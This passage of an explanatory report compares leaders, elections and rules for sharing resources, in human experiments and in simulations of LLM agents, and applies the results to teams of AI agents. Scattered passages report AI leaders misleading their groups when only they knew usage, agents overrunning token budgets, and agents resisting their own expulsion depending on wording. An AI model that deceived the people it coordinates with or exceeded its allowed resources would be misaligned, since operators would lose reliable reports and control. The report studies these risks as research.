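A rough calculation shows how much one candidate can affect equality. In GPT-4.1's balanced groups of eight under the honest instruction, the competitive candidate tried to catch an average of 13.3 tons a cycle, the individualist 5.7, the prosocial candidate 3.4 and the altruist 2.0. The group's average harvest leaves about 3.3 tons for each of the four voters. If every fisher always took these amounts, the index would be 0.69. If another voter replaced the competitive candidate, it would rise to 0.88, close to the leaderless groups' 0.86. The balanced groups actually scored lower, at 0.59,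 partly because catches varied from run to run.

The groups leaning towards altruism, which had no competitive candidate, were more equal. Their equality score averaged 0.81 across all settings, compared with 0.70 for balanced groups, and reached 0.91 with GPT-4o under the honest instruction. But GPT-4.1's groups scored only 0.69 to 0.74 even without a competitive candidate, so the presence of one can't explain the whole gap.

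Elections may also have restrained the competitive agents. In every setting, these agents tried to catch far less as candidates in balanced groups, where they seldom won, than as fixed leaders. With Gemini under the honest instruction, they tried to catch an average of 9.1 tons as candidates and 64.5 tons as fixed leaders. The averages cover different months, because groups with a fixed competitive leader rarely lasted beyond the first month. Still, most of the balanced Gemini groups survived all six cycles, which would have been very unlikely if one member had tried to take 64 tons at the start.

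The restraint might come from the winner's agenda, or from the competitive agent not being in charge. The published catches are averages for each value orientation, combining candidates in and out of office, so they don't show whether winning an election makes an agent take more. Experiments with people have tested this more directly.

### Do people take more when they lead?

*Social Decision Heuristics, Role Schemas, and the Consumption of Shared Resources* reports experiments in which about 70–75% of participants sharing a resource without a leader asked for an equal share. In a 1994 experiment by Samuelson and Allison, people given the title of supervisor tended to take more than an equal share, while subordinates did not.

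In 2005, de Cremer and van Dijk tested whether leaders do this because they feel entitled to more. They told 81 students that groups of five would share a resource of 900 units, and that everyone would get nothing if the group took too much. They randomly made some students leaders and the others followers. Each student believed they would be the first to take from the resource.

An equal share was 180 units. Leaders took an average of 204.6 and followers 188.4. Leaders felt more entitled to a larger share, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of the difference. In a second study, all 67 students were leaders, but half received a fake test result showing that they had the skills to lead, and the other half received one showing that they did not. Those with the good result took 195.0 units and the others 188.4. The legitimacy that made leaders take more in this study came from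 praise for their ability, and it might differ from the legitimacy gained by winning an election.

In their 2008 experiments, de Cremer and van Dijk compared appointed and elected leaders directly. They told 66 students that each belonged to a group of four sharing 90 points, worth 9 euros. They told some students that the experimenter had made them the leader, and others that the rest of the group had unanimously chosen them based on a personality questionnaire. All again believed they would take points first, and they decided anonymously.

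| Role | Average points taken | Feeling of social responsibility, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed leader | 30.7 | 5.0 |
| Elected leader | 23.6 | 5.9 |
| Follower | 23.5 | 4.7 |

Elected leaders and followers both took close to the equal share of 22.5 points. The appointed leaders' extra points would have reduced equality only modestly. If the other three members had split the remainder evenly, the equality index would have been about 0.91.

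Another experiment suggests that the appointed leaders' average can depend on a few very greedy people. Students first wrote about either a chair, which was meant to have no effect, or social responsibility. Among those who wrote about a chair, appointed leaders took 36.3 points on average and elected leaders took 24.5, but there were only 17 appointed leaders, and their takings varied about four times as much. Among those who wrote about social responsibility, appointed leaders took 25.1 points on average and elected leaders took 28.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

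The elections were also fake. Nobody campaigned or voted, and each "winner" was told that everyone else had agreed on them. A leader who wins by one vote may feel less grateful to the group, and one who manages a lake for months has more chances to find reasons to take extra.

People may also judge elected leaders more strictly. De Cremer and van Dijk asked another 95 students to judge the leader of a four-person team who took part of a bonus of 90 units. Students who read that the leader took 15 units, about the average, found this acceptable whether the leader was elected or appointed. When the leader took 22 units, described as more than average, acceptance fell to 4.1 out of 7 for appointed leaders and 3.2 for elected ones. An equal share would have been 22.5 units, so the students were objecting to a leader who took more than average but not more than an equal share.

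In an experiment reported in *Does “Being Chosen to Lead” Induce Non-selfish Behavior?*, Drazen and Ozbay (2019) also found that elected leaders chose an unselfish policy significantly more often than appointed ones. When elected leaders acted unselfishly, they favoured the voter over the losing candidate, whereas appointed leaders did not. An election can therefore reduce inequality between leader and followers but create it between supporters and opponents, as in the Pittsburgh groups where a bare majority exploited the rest.

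Group members whom a leader favours may not object. Kopelman and colleagues report that in Wit and Wilke's study of leaders who divide a resource, participants who received too much largely ignored what the leader or the other followers got.

Van Dijk and de Cremer (2006), in *Self-benefiting in the allocation of scarce resources*, found that selfish leaders took more than prosocial ones, while followers took similar amounts whether they were selfish or prosocial. If voters can identify prosocial candidates, an election could make a group more equal even if winning doesn't change how anyone behaves.

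### Promises to divide the proceeds fairly

Leaders who divide the proceeds affect equality more directly than leaders who only harvest alongside everyone else. In *Pre-Election Communication in Public Good Games with Endogenous Leaders*, Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024) studied the first kind, with 144 participants in 36 groups of four at the University of Potsdam.

Each member first wrote a statement about how they would lead. After reading one another's statements, each gave three votes to one member, two to another, one to a third and none to the last. The computer then picked one ballot at random and drew the leader from it, where each vote gave a member a one-in-six chance.

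Each member had 100 points and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. The leader contributed first, in view of the others. After everyone had contributed, the leader could keep any part of the fund, and the other three split the rest equally. The game had only one round, so leaders did not face another election.

Bruttel and colleagues used two tests of fairness. The strict test required that the leader's share of the fund be no larger than the leader's share of the contributions, and 59% of participants passed. The looser test required only that each follower get back at least the followers' average contribution, and 75% passed. If everyone contributed 100 points, the fund would hold 640, and a leader could keep up to 160 under the strict test and up to 340 under the looser one. A leader who kept 340 would leave each follower with 100,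 so the followers would gain nothing from cooperating, and the leader would get more than three times as much from the fund as each follower.

Candidates' statements gave some indication of how they would behave. Each additional word about fairness, such as "equal" or "quarter", was associated with a 5.5-point higher chance of passing the strict test. In statements without conditional words such as "if" or "would", the figure was 9.5 points. Voters also preferred candidates who wrote more about fairness, but they didn't take conditional wording into account. But these word counts explained only about 3% of the variation in who was fair, so even voters who read the statements carefully could elect a selfish leader.

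The percentages describe how all 144 participants, not just the winners, would have divided the fund. They decided before knowing who had won, so they had little chance to develop the responsibility that de Cremer and van Dijk's elected leaders felt. Bruttel and colleagues also had no appointed leaders for comparison. Their experiment shows that many people would share fairly if they led, but it doesn't show that elections make them fairer.

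False promises can be especially harmful to equality. Bruttel and colleagues cite a common-pool experiment by Eisenkopf and Bächtiger in which people who believed such promises contributed a lot and got little back.

### Leaders who claim a share first

In *Limiting the Leader* (Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam, 2022), students at Florida State University played in teams of four for 20 rounds, with one member of each team chosen at random to lead throughout. Everyone received 20 tokens a round and could invest any of them in a common project, which returned 1.6 tokens for each one invested. The leaders had to announce their own share before anyone invested.

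At the start of each round, the leader claimed a number of tokens from the project's revenue. The leader also decided whether the team would split the rest equally or in proportion to what each member invested. The proportional rule gave people a strong reason to invest. Using it was free in 16 teams and cost the leader 20 tokens in another 16.

Suppose that the rule is free, all four members invest everything, and the leader claims x tokens. The project yields 128 tokens, and each follower earns

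(128 − x)/4 = 32 − x/4.

A follower who keeps the tokens instead of investing them earns 20, so cooperation benefits followers as long as x is below 48. Boosey and colleagues treat a claim of up to 24 as fair in this version, because at or below that level followers who care only about their own earnings should invest everything, whatever the others do. But a claim of 24 gives the leader 50 tokens and each follower 26, so a leader who is fair by this definition can still earn almost twice as much as each follower.

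The last row of this table is for 12 teams without a leader, which switched to the proportional rule automatically whenever their revenue covered its cost of 20 tokens.

| Average earnings per round | Leader | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule free | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Proportional rule costs 20 | 29.7 | 20.8 |
| No leader, automatic rule | – | 24.8 |

When teams with a leader got the rule for free, the members other than the leader still earned slightly less than people in leaderless teams, which had to pay for theirs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leadership, because the leaderless teams' rule was automatic and they didn't have to decide whether to use it. But it shows that a good rule can work without a leader who takes a large share.

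The equality index for these average earnings is 0.91 with the free rule and 0.93 with the costly one. These scores look high because the earnings include the 20 tokens that each person could have kept without cooperating. Of what the team earned beyond that, the leader got about 60% with the free rule and 79% with the costly one.

Followers had some power to limit the leader by investing less. When leaders chose the free proportional rule, each extra token they claimed reduced the others' combined investment by about a third of a token, and investment fell sharply when claims exceeded the fair level. Nearly half of these leaders kept their claims modest and persuaded their teams to invest heavily.

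The followers in Tilburg received part of the gain, but in an experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues, cited by Boosey and colleagues, leaders raised their team's output and kept almost all of the improvement. In a follow-up, members could decide how much of the revenue the leader controlled, and they usually allowed less than half.

### Equality of catch, income and say

AgentElect's index measures only the catch, while Borah's index for the kings measured earnings. The Potsdam and Florida experiments also measured income, but they had no stock that could run out. De Cremer and van Dijk recorded what one person would take before anyone else did, so they could not compare shares within a complete group.

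An equal catch might also be unfair to a leader who does extra work, such as settling disputes or checking boats. In de Cremer and van Dijk's experiments, however, the leaders did no extra work, and some still felt entitled to more than an equal share.

None of these experiments measured whether members had an equal say. AgentElect's rules give members an unequal say because ordinary voters can never write an agenda. A group could score 1 for equality even if the same few members wrote every agenda.

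The published results on who mentions whom in AgentElect's discussions don't settle this, because they compare types of candidates and leave out ordinary voters. It would be more informative to record each member's preferred quota before the discussion and see whose preference the final quota came closest to. In the group Julia led, for example, the final quota was closer to what the losing candidate, Jack, had asked for than to her first proposal.

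## What the results suggest for systems of cooperating AI agents

AI agents that work side by side often share computing resources. Coding agents that run under one account share per-minute limits on requests and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), as well as network connections and a spending quota. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once through one account. Three crashed, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the service could have handled all 11 if their requests had been five seconds apart. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem among customers of cloud services, who compete for processor memory and delay one another.

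These resources resemble the lake because whatever one agent uses is unavailable to the others, but most of them don't grow back the way fish do. A limit of 50 requests per minute allows another 50 in the next minute, no matter how many the agents have just made. Overuse causes crashes and delays but doesn't shrink the later supply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a pool of credits that an organisation resets daily, much like the pool in Ostrom's token experiments, which reset every round. A fixed project budget never grows back, so it has no sustainable rate of use.

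The lake is a better model for energy and water. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents, told to keep themselves running, draw on a shared reserve of renewable electricity. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough to meet their needs and overdrew it when it did not.

It is also much easier to limit access to computing resources than to a lake, because a program can count requests and refuse any beyond a set limit. Equal shares matter less among agents than among fishers, because a fisher's catch is their income, while an agent spends tokens on a job for somebody else. The agent with the hardest task may need most of the budget. Equality becomes important when the agents work for different people who all paid for the same pool.

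### Does a team need a leader?

An ordinary program can do some of a leader's work. Agyemang and colleagues built a scheduler that limits how many requests run at once, retries failed ones and gives each agent a token budget. In tests on a simulated service with at least ten agents, 72–100% of the agents failed without the scheduler and 0–18% failed with it. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the gain would be smaller for agents that already retry. Retrying was the most useful function. When the scheduler only limited simultaneous requests, 82% of the agents still failed.

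If a scheduler can ration the requests, an AI leader is useful mainly for dividing up the work and checking it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on six sets of practical tasks, giving every team the same tools and computing budget. In some teams, one agent directed the others. In others, the agents discussed the work as equals or did not communicate at all. This table compares each kind of team with a single agent on five of the six sets:

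| Task | One agent leads | Equals who talk | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Fixing software | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Teams with a leader did better than teams of equals on two sets of tasks and worse on three, and their success rates never differed by more than five percentage points. Communication made a larger difference than having a leader. On the sixth set, which used a computer's command line, teams with a leader did 19% worse than a single agent. On average across all the tasks, teams did no better than a single agent, so the first decision is whether to use a team at all.

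*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for central direction. Teams of up to five agents worked on 20 related pieces of code. When the agents received their tasks in advance, the typical team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent and failed 4 tests along the way. When the agents chose their own tasks, the typical team worked only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent and failed 19. These agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the earlier steps were ready. But they could take over from a slow teammate, which nearly halved the time they spent waiting for the slowest member.

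The experimenters, not a lead agent, assigned those tasks, so the result is better evidence for having a settled plan than for having a leader. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), a lead agent did assign the others their roles. Eight-agent teams with a lead scored 0.64 for quality, compared with 0.50 for teams whose members all chose their roles simultaneously. But teams scored 0.72 when members worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles after seeing the earlier members' finished work. The same arrangement beat a lead agent by 12–14% in larger teams running on three stronger models. Another language model scored the teams, and working in turn would be slow in a large team, but the result suggests that agents can coordinate well if they see one another's finished work.

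Groups of agents without a leader may also fail to use their best member's expertise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that self-organising teams did up to 41% worse than their most expert agent, even when they knew which one it was. The agents preferred to reach consensus instead of deferring to the expert. This preference also made the teams more resistant to hostile members, so a group that learns to defer to an expert may become easier for a bad leader to mislead.

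In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), the agents maintain a shared chart of who is doing what, which gives them a plan without a permanent leader. None of these teams had a shared resource to preserve, but the results fit the suspicion that AgentElect's leaders helped mainly by announcing a quota before the first harvest. A scheduler or a short meeting could also provide that quota.

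### Laws that agents write and vote on

A group can also give authority to rules instead of a leader. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim into GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, penalise overfishing, move savings between agents or expel a member. Before the vote, the simulation tries each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a preview. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force. Unlike an agenda in AgentElect, a law binds every agent.

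Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the whole group. An agent that catches less uses its savings, and it starves when they run out. Rehm tested eight models on three lakes. One lake could feed everyone, while the other two shrank during the game. In this table, a group counts as surviving intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if it has expelled someone.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Survived intact without laws | Survived intact with laws |
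|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised intact survival by 22.5 percentage points on the abundant lake and had little or no effect on the others. Each percentage is based on 40 runs. A gain this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if it were the only comparison, but about 21% of the time after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

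The smallest lake could feed four agents, since four need exactly 28 units. Expelling one member early would therefore have saved the rest. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws had previews that named agents to be expelled, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35% of catch caps. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 such laws would have expelled at least two members, which was more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed.

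When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, intact survival on the smallest lake rose from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. These dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than the voting groups. Two changes that kept the vote each raised survival to 27.5%. One gave the agents more time to reason, and all 11 successful groups expelled somebody. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. When the lake yields 28 units, the group is 7 short each round, so 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds. Most groups with a treasury still failed, partly because they had to pass a law before anyone could use it.

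How a proposal appears on the ballot can matter as much as what it does. Rehm tested one expulsion law and varied only when it would take effect. The law received 8% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not missed it. The agents' willingness to leave also depended on what they read. Under the worst scarcity, they accepted their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

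An operator who lets agents vote on rules should therefore control how the ballot presents each rule, and test whether small changes in wording alter the result. Expulsion needs particular care, because an expelled agent could leave somebody's work unfinished.

### Choosing a leader, and for how long

An election is useful only if the candidates differ. Copies of one model with the same instructions offer voters hardly any choice, so an operator who controls the whole team might as well appoint one of them. The AgentElect results favour appointing a leader over electing one only if whoever makes the appointment can reliably pick a prosocial agent. The operator can test candidates in hundreds of trial runs, which is hardly possible with people. These trials could help identify a prosocial agent, although an agent that behaves well in a trial may behave differently under new instructions.

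Elections make more sense when the agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation may distrust a leader chosen by another. The voters then need reliable records of how the candidates have behaved, which the agents could build up by first working without a leader.

Nobody has established whether voting makes AI agents more cooperative, as it seemed to do in some experiments with people. An operator who wants agents to respect a limit needs this effect less, because the operator can enforce the limit directly.

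The evidence on terms of office is thinner still. AgentElect compared monthly elections with permanent leaders but tested no terms in between. Leaders who know when their term will end may take everything shortly before then, as most of the Tilburg leaders did. Not telling a leader which round is the last removes one reason to do this. But the prospect of more time in office restrains an agent only if its goals include what happens during that time. An agent that runs for one task and then shuts down may have no reason to preserve a shared budget for the next. Until someone tests terms of other lengths, it seems sensible to keep a leader with a good record and let the operator remove it at any time.

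### What the leader may see and take

If only the leader knows how much everyone has used, the leader can mislead the group, as SovSim's kings usually did when they could. A computer system doesn't need this arrangement. In Agyemang and colleagues' system, every request passes through one program, which counts the tokens. That program could send the counts directly to all the agents, and the leader would interpret them and propose a plan.

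How much a leader can take matters even more. Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 across the 11 models between the share of the remaining pool that leaders took and how long the pool lasted. That is partly arithmetic, since taking most of a pool destroys it. A firm limit on the leader's own use prevents such depletion whatever the leader's motives. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler warns an agent when it has used 85% of its token budget, then saves its work and stops it at 100%.

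Such limits need enforcement. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It also describes a common kind of gateway that measures a request's cost only after the request has finished, so it can refuse only later requests. Suppose a team has $1 left and ten agents each send a $1 request at the same moment. The gateway could let all ten through, and the team would overspend by $9. Reserving the money before each request prevents this, as long as the program doesn't underestimate the cost.

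An operator could also give the leader no share of the resource, as with the monitors in Uganda. This is harder with an AI leader that needs tokens to do its job, but the operator can give it a separate budget.

### Telling agents how to regard one another

Choosing a leader also affects whom the other agents trust and follow. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested such relations directly in GovSim's fishery in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They told the agents how favourably to regard each other, how far to believe each other, or how readily to follow each other's proposals. The instructions were positive or negative for each pair, and every agent could see all the instructions. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

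Groups of three generally managed the lake better when all their relations were positive than when all were negative. The difference was clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. But positive relations did not reliably improve results compared with not mentioning relations at all. Groups of five running on GPT-4.1 scored about the same with or without positive relations, Llama-3.3-70B often did better with them, and the other two models sometimes did worse. In 11 of 12 combinations, groups of three did worse even when told that their relations were neutral than when relations were not mentioned.

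Shen and colleagues also varied which pairs in a group of five had a stated relation. In a chain, each agent had relations only with its neighbours. In a star, one central agent had a relation with each of the others, and in a tree, the relations branched out in stages. When Llama agents were instructed to follow one another's proposals, the score for managing the lake rose by 41 points in a chain, 27 in a star and less than 1 in a tree. But results varied most across models and types of relation in chains, so we can't conclude from these figures that chains are better in general. The figures also don't measure the effect of a leader, because the central agent in a star had no special authority and all the agents could still talk to one another.

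Agreement helps a group on the lake only if the limit it agrees on is safe. In a separate test by Shen and colleagues, three agents debated exam questions. Telling a team of open models to follow one another, rather than resist, raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 34% to 77%, but lowered the share of those agreements that were correct from 67% to 58%. A leader who sets a bad quota could therefore do more harm in a group that agrees readily. Operators should check whether the resource can sustain a quota, not just how many agents support it.

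### Agents that all act alike

Agents can learn restraint without a leader if each evaluates an action by what would happen if every agent took it. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this idea, which recalls the philosopher Immanuel Kant, into a learning rule. The rule adapts Q-learning, in which a program estimates the eventual reward from each action in each situation and updates those estimates with experience. A Kant-Q agent updates its estimates only after rounds in which every agent took the same action.

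Suppose five agents share a lake that is full at 100 tons of fish, and the fish left in it double every month. If all of them take 20 tons, each gets 20 once and the lake is empty. If all take 10, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and each can take 10 again next month. An ordinary learner also considers taking 50 tons while the others take 10, which looks even better. A Kant-Q agent learns only from cases where all the agents act the same way, so it ignores this one and settles on 10.

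In Bharadwaj and colleagues' version of the fishery, groups of 5 and 200 Kant-Q agents preserved the lake for all 12 months. Every agent caught 120 tons, for an equality index of 1. Groups of ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. Five agents that learned from the group's average catch caught nearly as much as the Kant-Q agents, averaging 113 tons each, but they had no incentive to divide the fish equally, and their equality index was only 0.70.

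The agents' success depended on sharing a random number generator during training, so that they all tried the same catch at the same time. Without it, five agents choosing at random among the eight possible catches would all match only about once in 4,096 rounds. When the agents explored separately, groups of five lasted 5.4 months on average, and groups of 200 lasted only one month.

Kant-Q also assumes that the agents have identical roles and interests. Its agents neither notice nor punish a member who ignores the rule, so one greedy newcomer could exploit them. Kant-Q is therefore best suited to a fleet of identical agents under one operator. The Kant-Q agents were simple learning programs, not language models, but Piatti and colleagues helped LLM agents in a similar way by adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone exceeded the limit.

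### An AI planner that takes nothing

Another substitute for a leader is a planner that divides the resource but has no share in it. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner to do this for groups of four people. The pool started at its limit of 200 units. In each round, the planner handed out units, and each person kept part of their share and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit. If the planner handed out all 200 units, the players had to return about 143 to refill the pool, which left about 14 for each of them.

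The planner's goal was to maximise what the players kept over the whole game. It first practised on simulated players that imitated people, and then Koster and colleagues compared it with three simple rules in 160 groups of real people:

| How the pool was divided | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Approximate equality index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 0.9 |
| Halfway between equal and proportional | 30% | 0.9 |
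| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0.6 |
| AI planner | 65% | 0.8 |

Equal shares let people keep everything and rely on others to refill the pool. The proportional rule avoided this, but a player who returned nothing even once never received anything again, so no game under it ended with all four players still taking part. The AI planner usually excluded such players for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. Its players kept about two and a half times as much in total as those under the proportional rule, and more than half of its games that lasted to the end still had all four players.

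Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. If the pool holds R units, a player who returned c of the C units that came back last round receives

wR/4 + (1 − w)Rc/C, where w = (R/200)²².

With 180 units in the pool, w is about 0.1, so the shares depend mostly on what each player returned. With 200, w is 1 and everyone receives 50. The simple rule produced about as much for the players as the first AI planner and shared it more equally. A retrained planner later produced somewhat more but shared it less equally than the simple rule, which people considered fairer and preferred to play under.

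Players in this game can take only what the planner hands out, so the resource is more like a computing budget than a lake. The game is therefore a useful model for an operator who divides tokens among agents. The operator might prefer a rule that they can explain to the people whose agents receive less. But Koster and colleagues' players were people in Britain and the United States, and AI agents may respond differently to being excluded and readmitted.

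### How far the results carry over

A majority vote among copies of one model can be less reliable than one among independent voters, because the copies may make the same errors. Suppose each of five voters judges a candidate correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. AgentElect, SovSim and Shen and colleagues' fishery all used one model per group. Groups that mix models might vote more independently, but models with similar training may still share some errors.

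Faulkner and colleagues instructed some candidates to be selfish, and those candidates were often open about it. A deployed agent's aims depend on its training, its operator and its task, and it might serve one customer at the expense of others without describing itself as selfish. Rehm found that a single sentence could change whether an agent accepted its own removal, which makes assigned characters look even less like lasting motives.

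Most of the models tested are older or weaker than the best ones in use in late 2026. Rehm tested some newer models, but many were small versions. Better models should be better at calculating a safe catch, and extra reasoning did help Rehm's groups. But more capable models won't necessarily limit their catch. GPT-5's groups did much worse than GPT-4o's under SovSim's kings, and Rehm cites other studies in which stronger reasoning made agents less cooperative. An operator would have to repeat the tests with the models it plans to use.

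An AI leader's honesty is also uncertain. The lead agents in the task experiments had no separate interest to pursue, so those experiments provide little evidence about a leader that could gain by giving false reports. Independent records of use and firm limits on what the leader takes would reduce the damage from a dishonest leader, but only if somebody has the authority to impose them. A company can impose them on its own agents. When agents from several companies draw on the same reservoir or power line, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that those that hold back will quickly lose out to those that don't. Like the fishers, such a group has to limit its use of a shared resource and settle who will enforce the rules.
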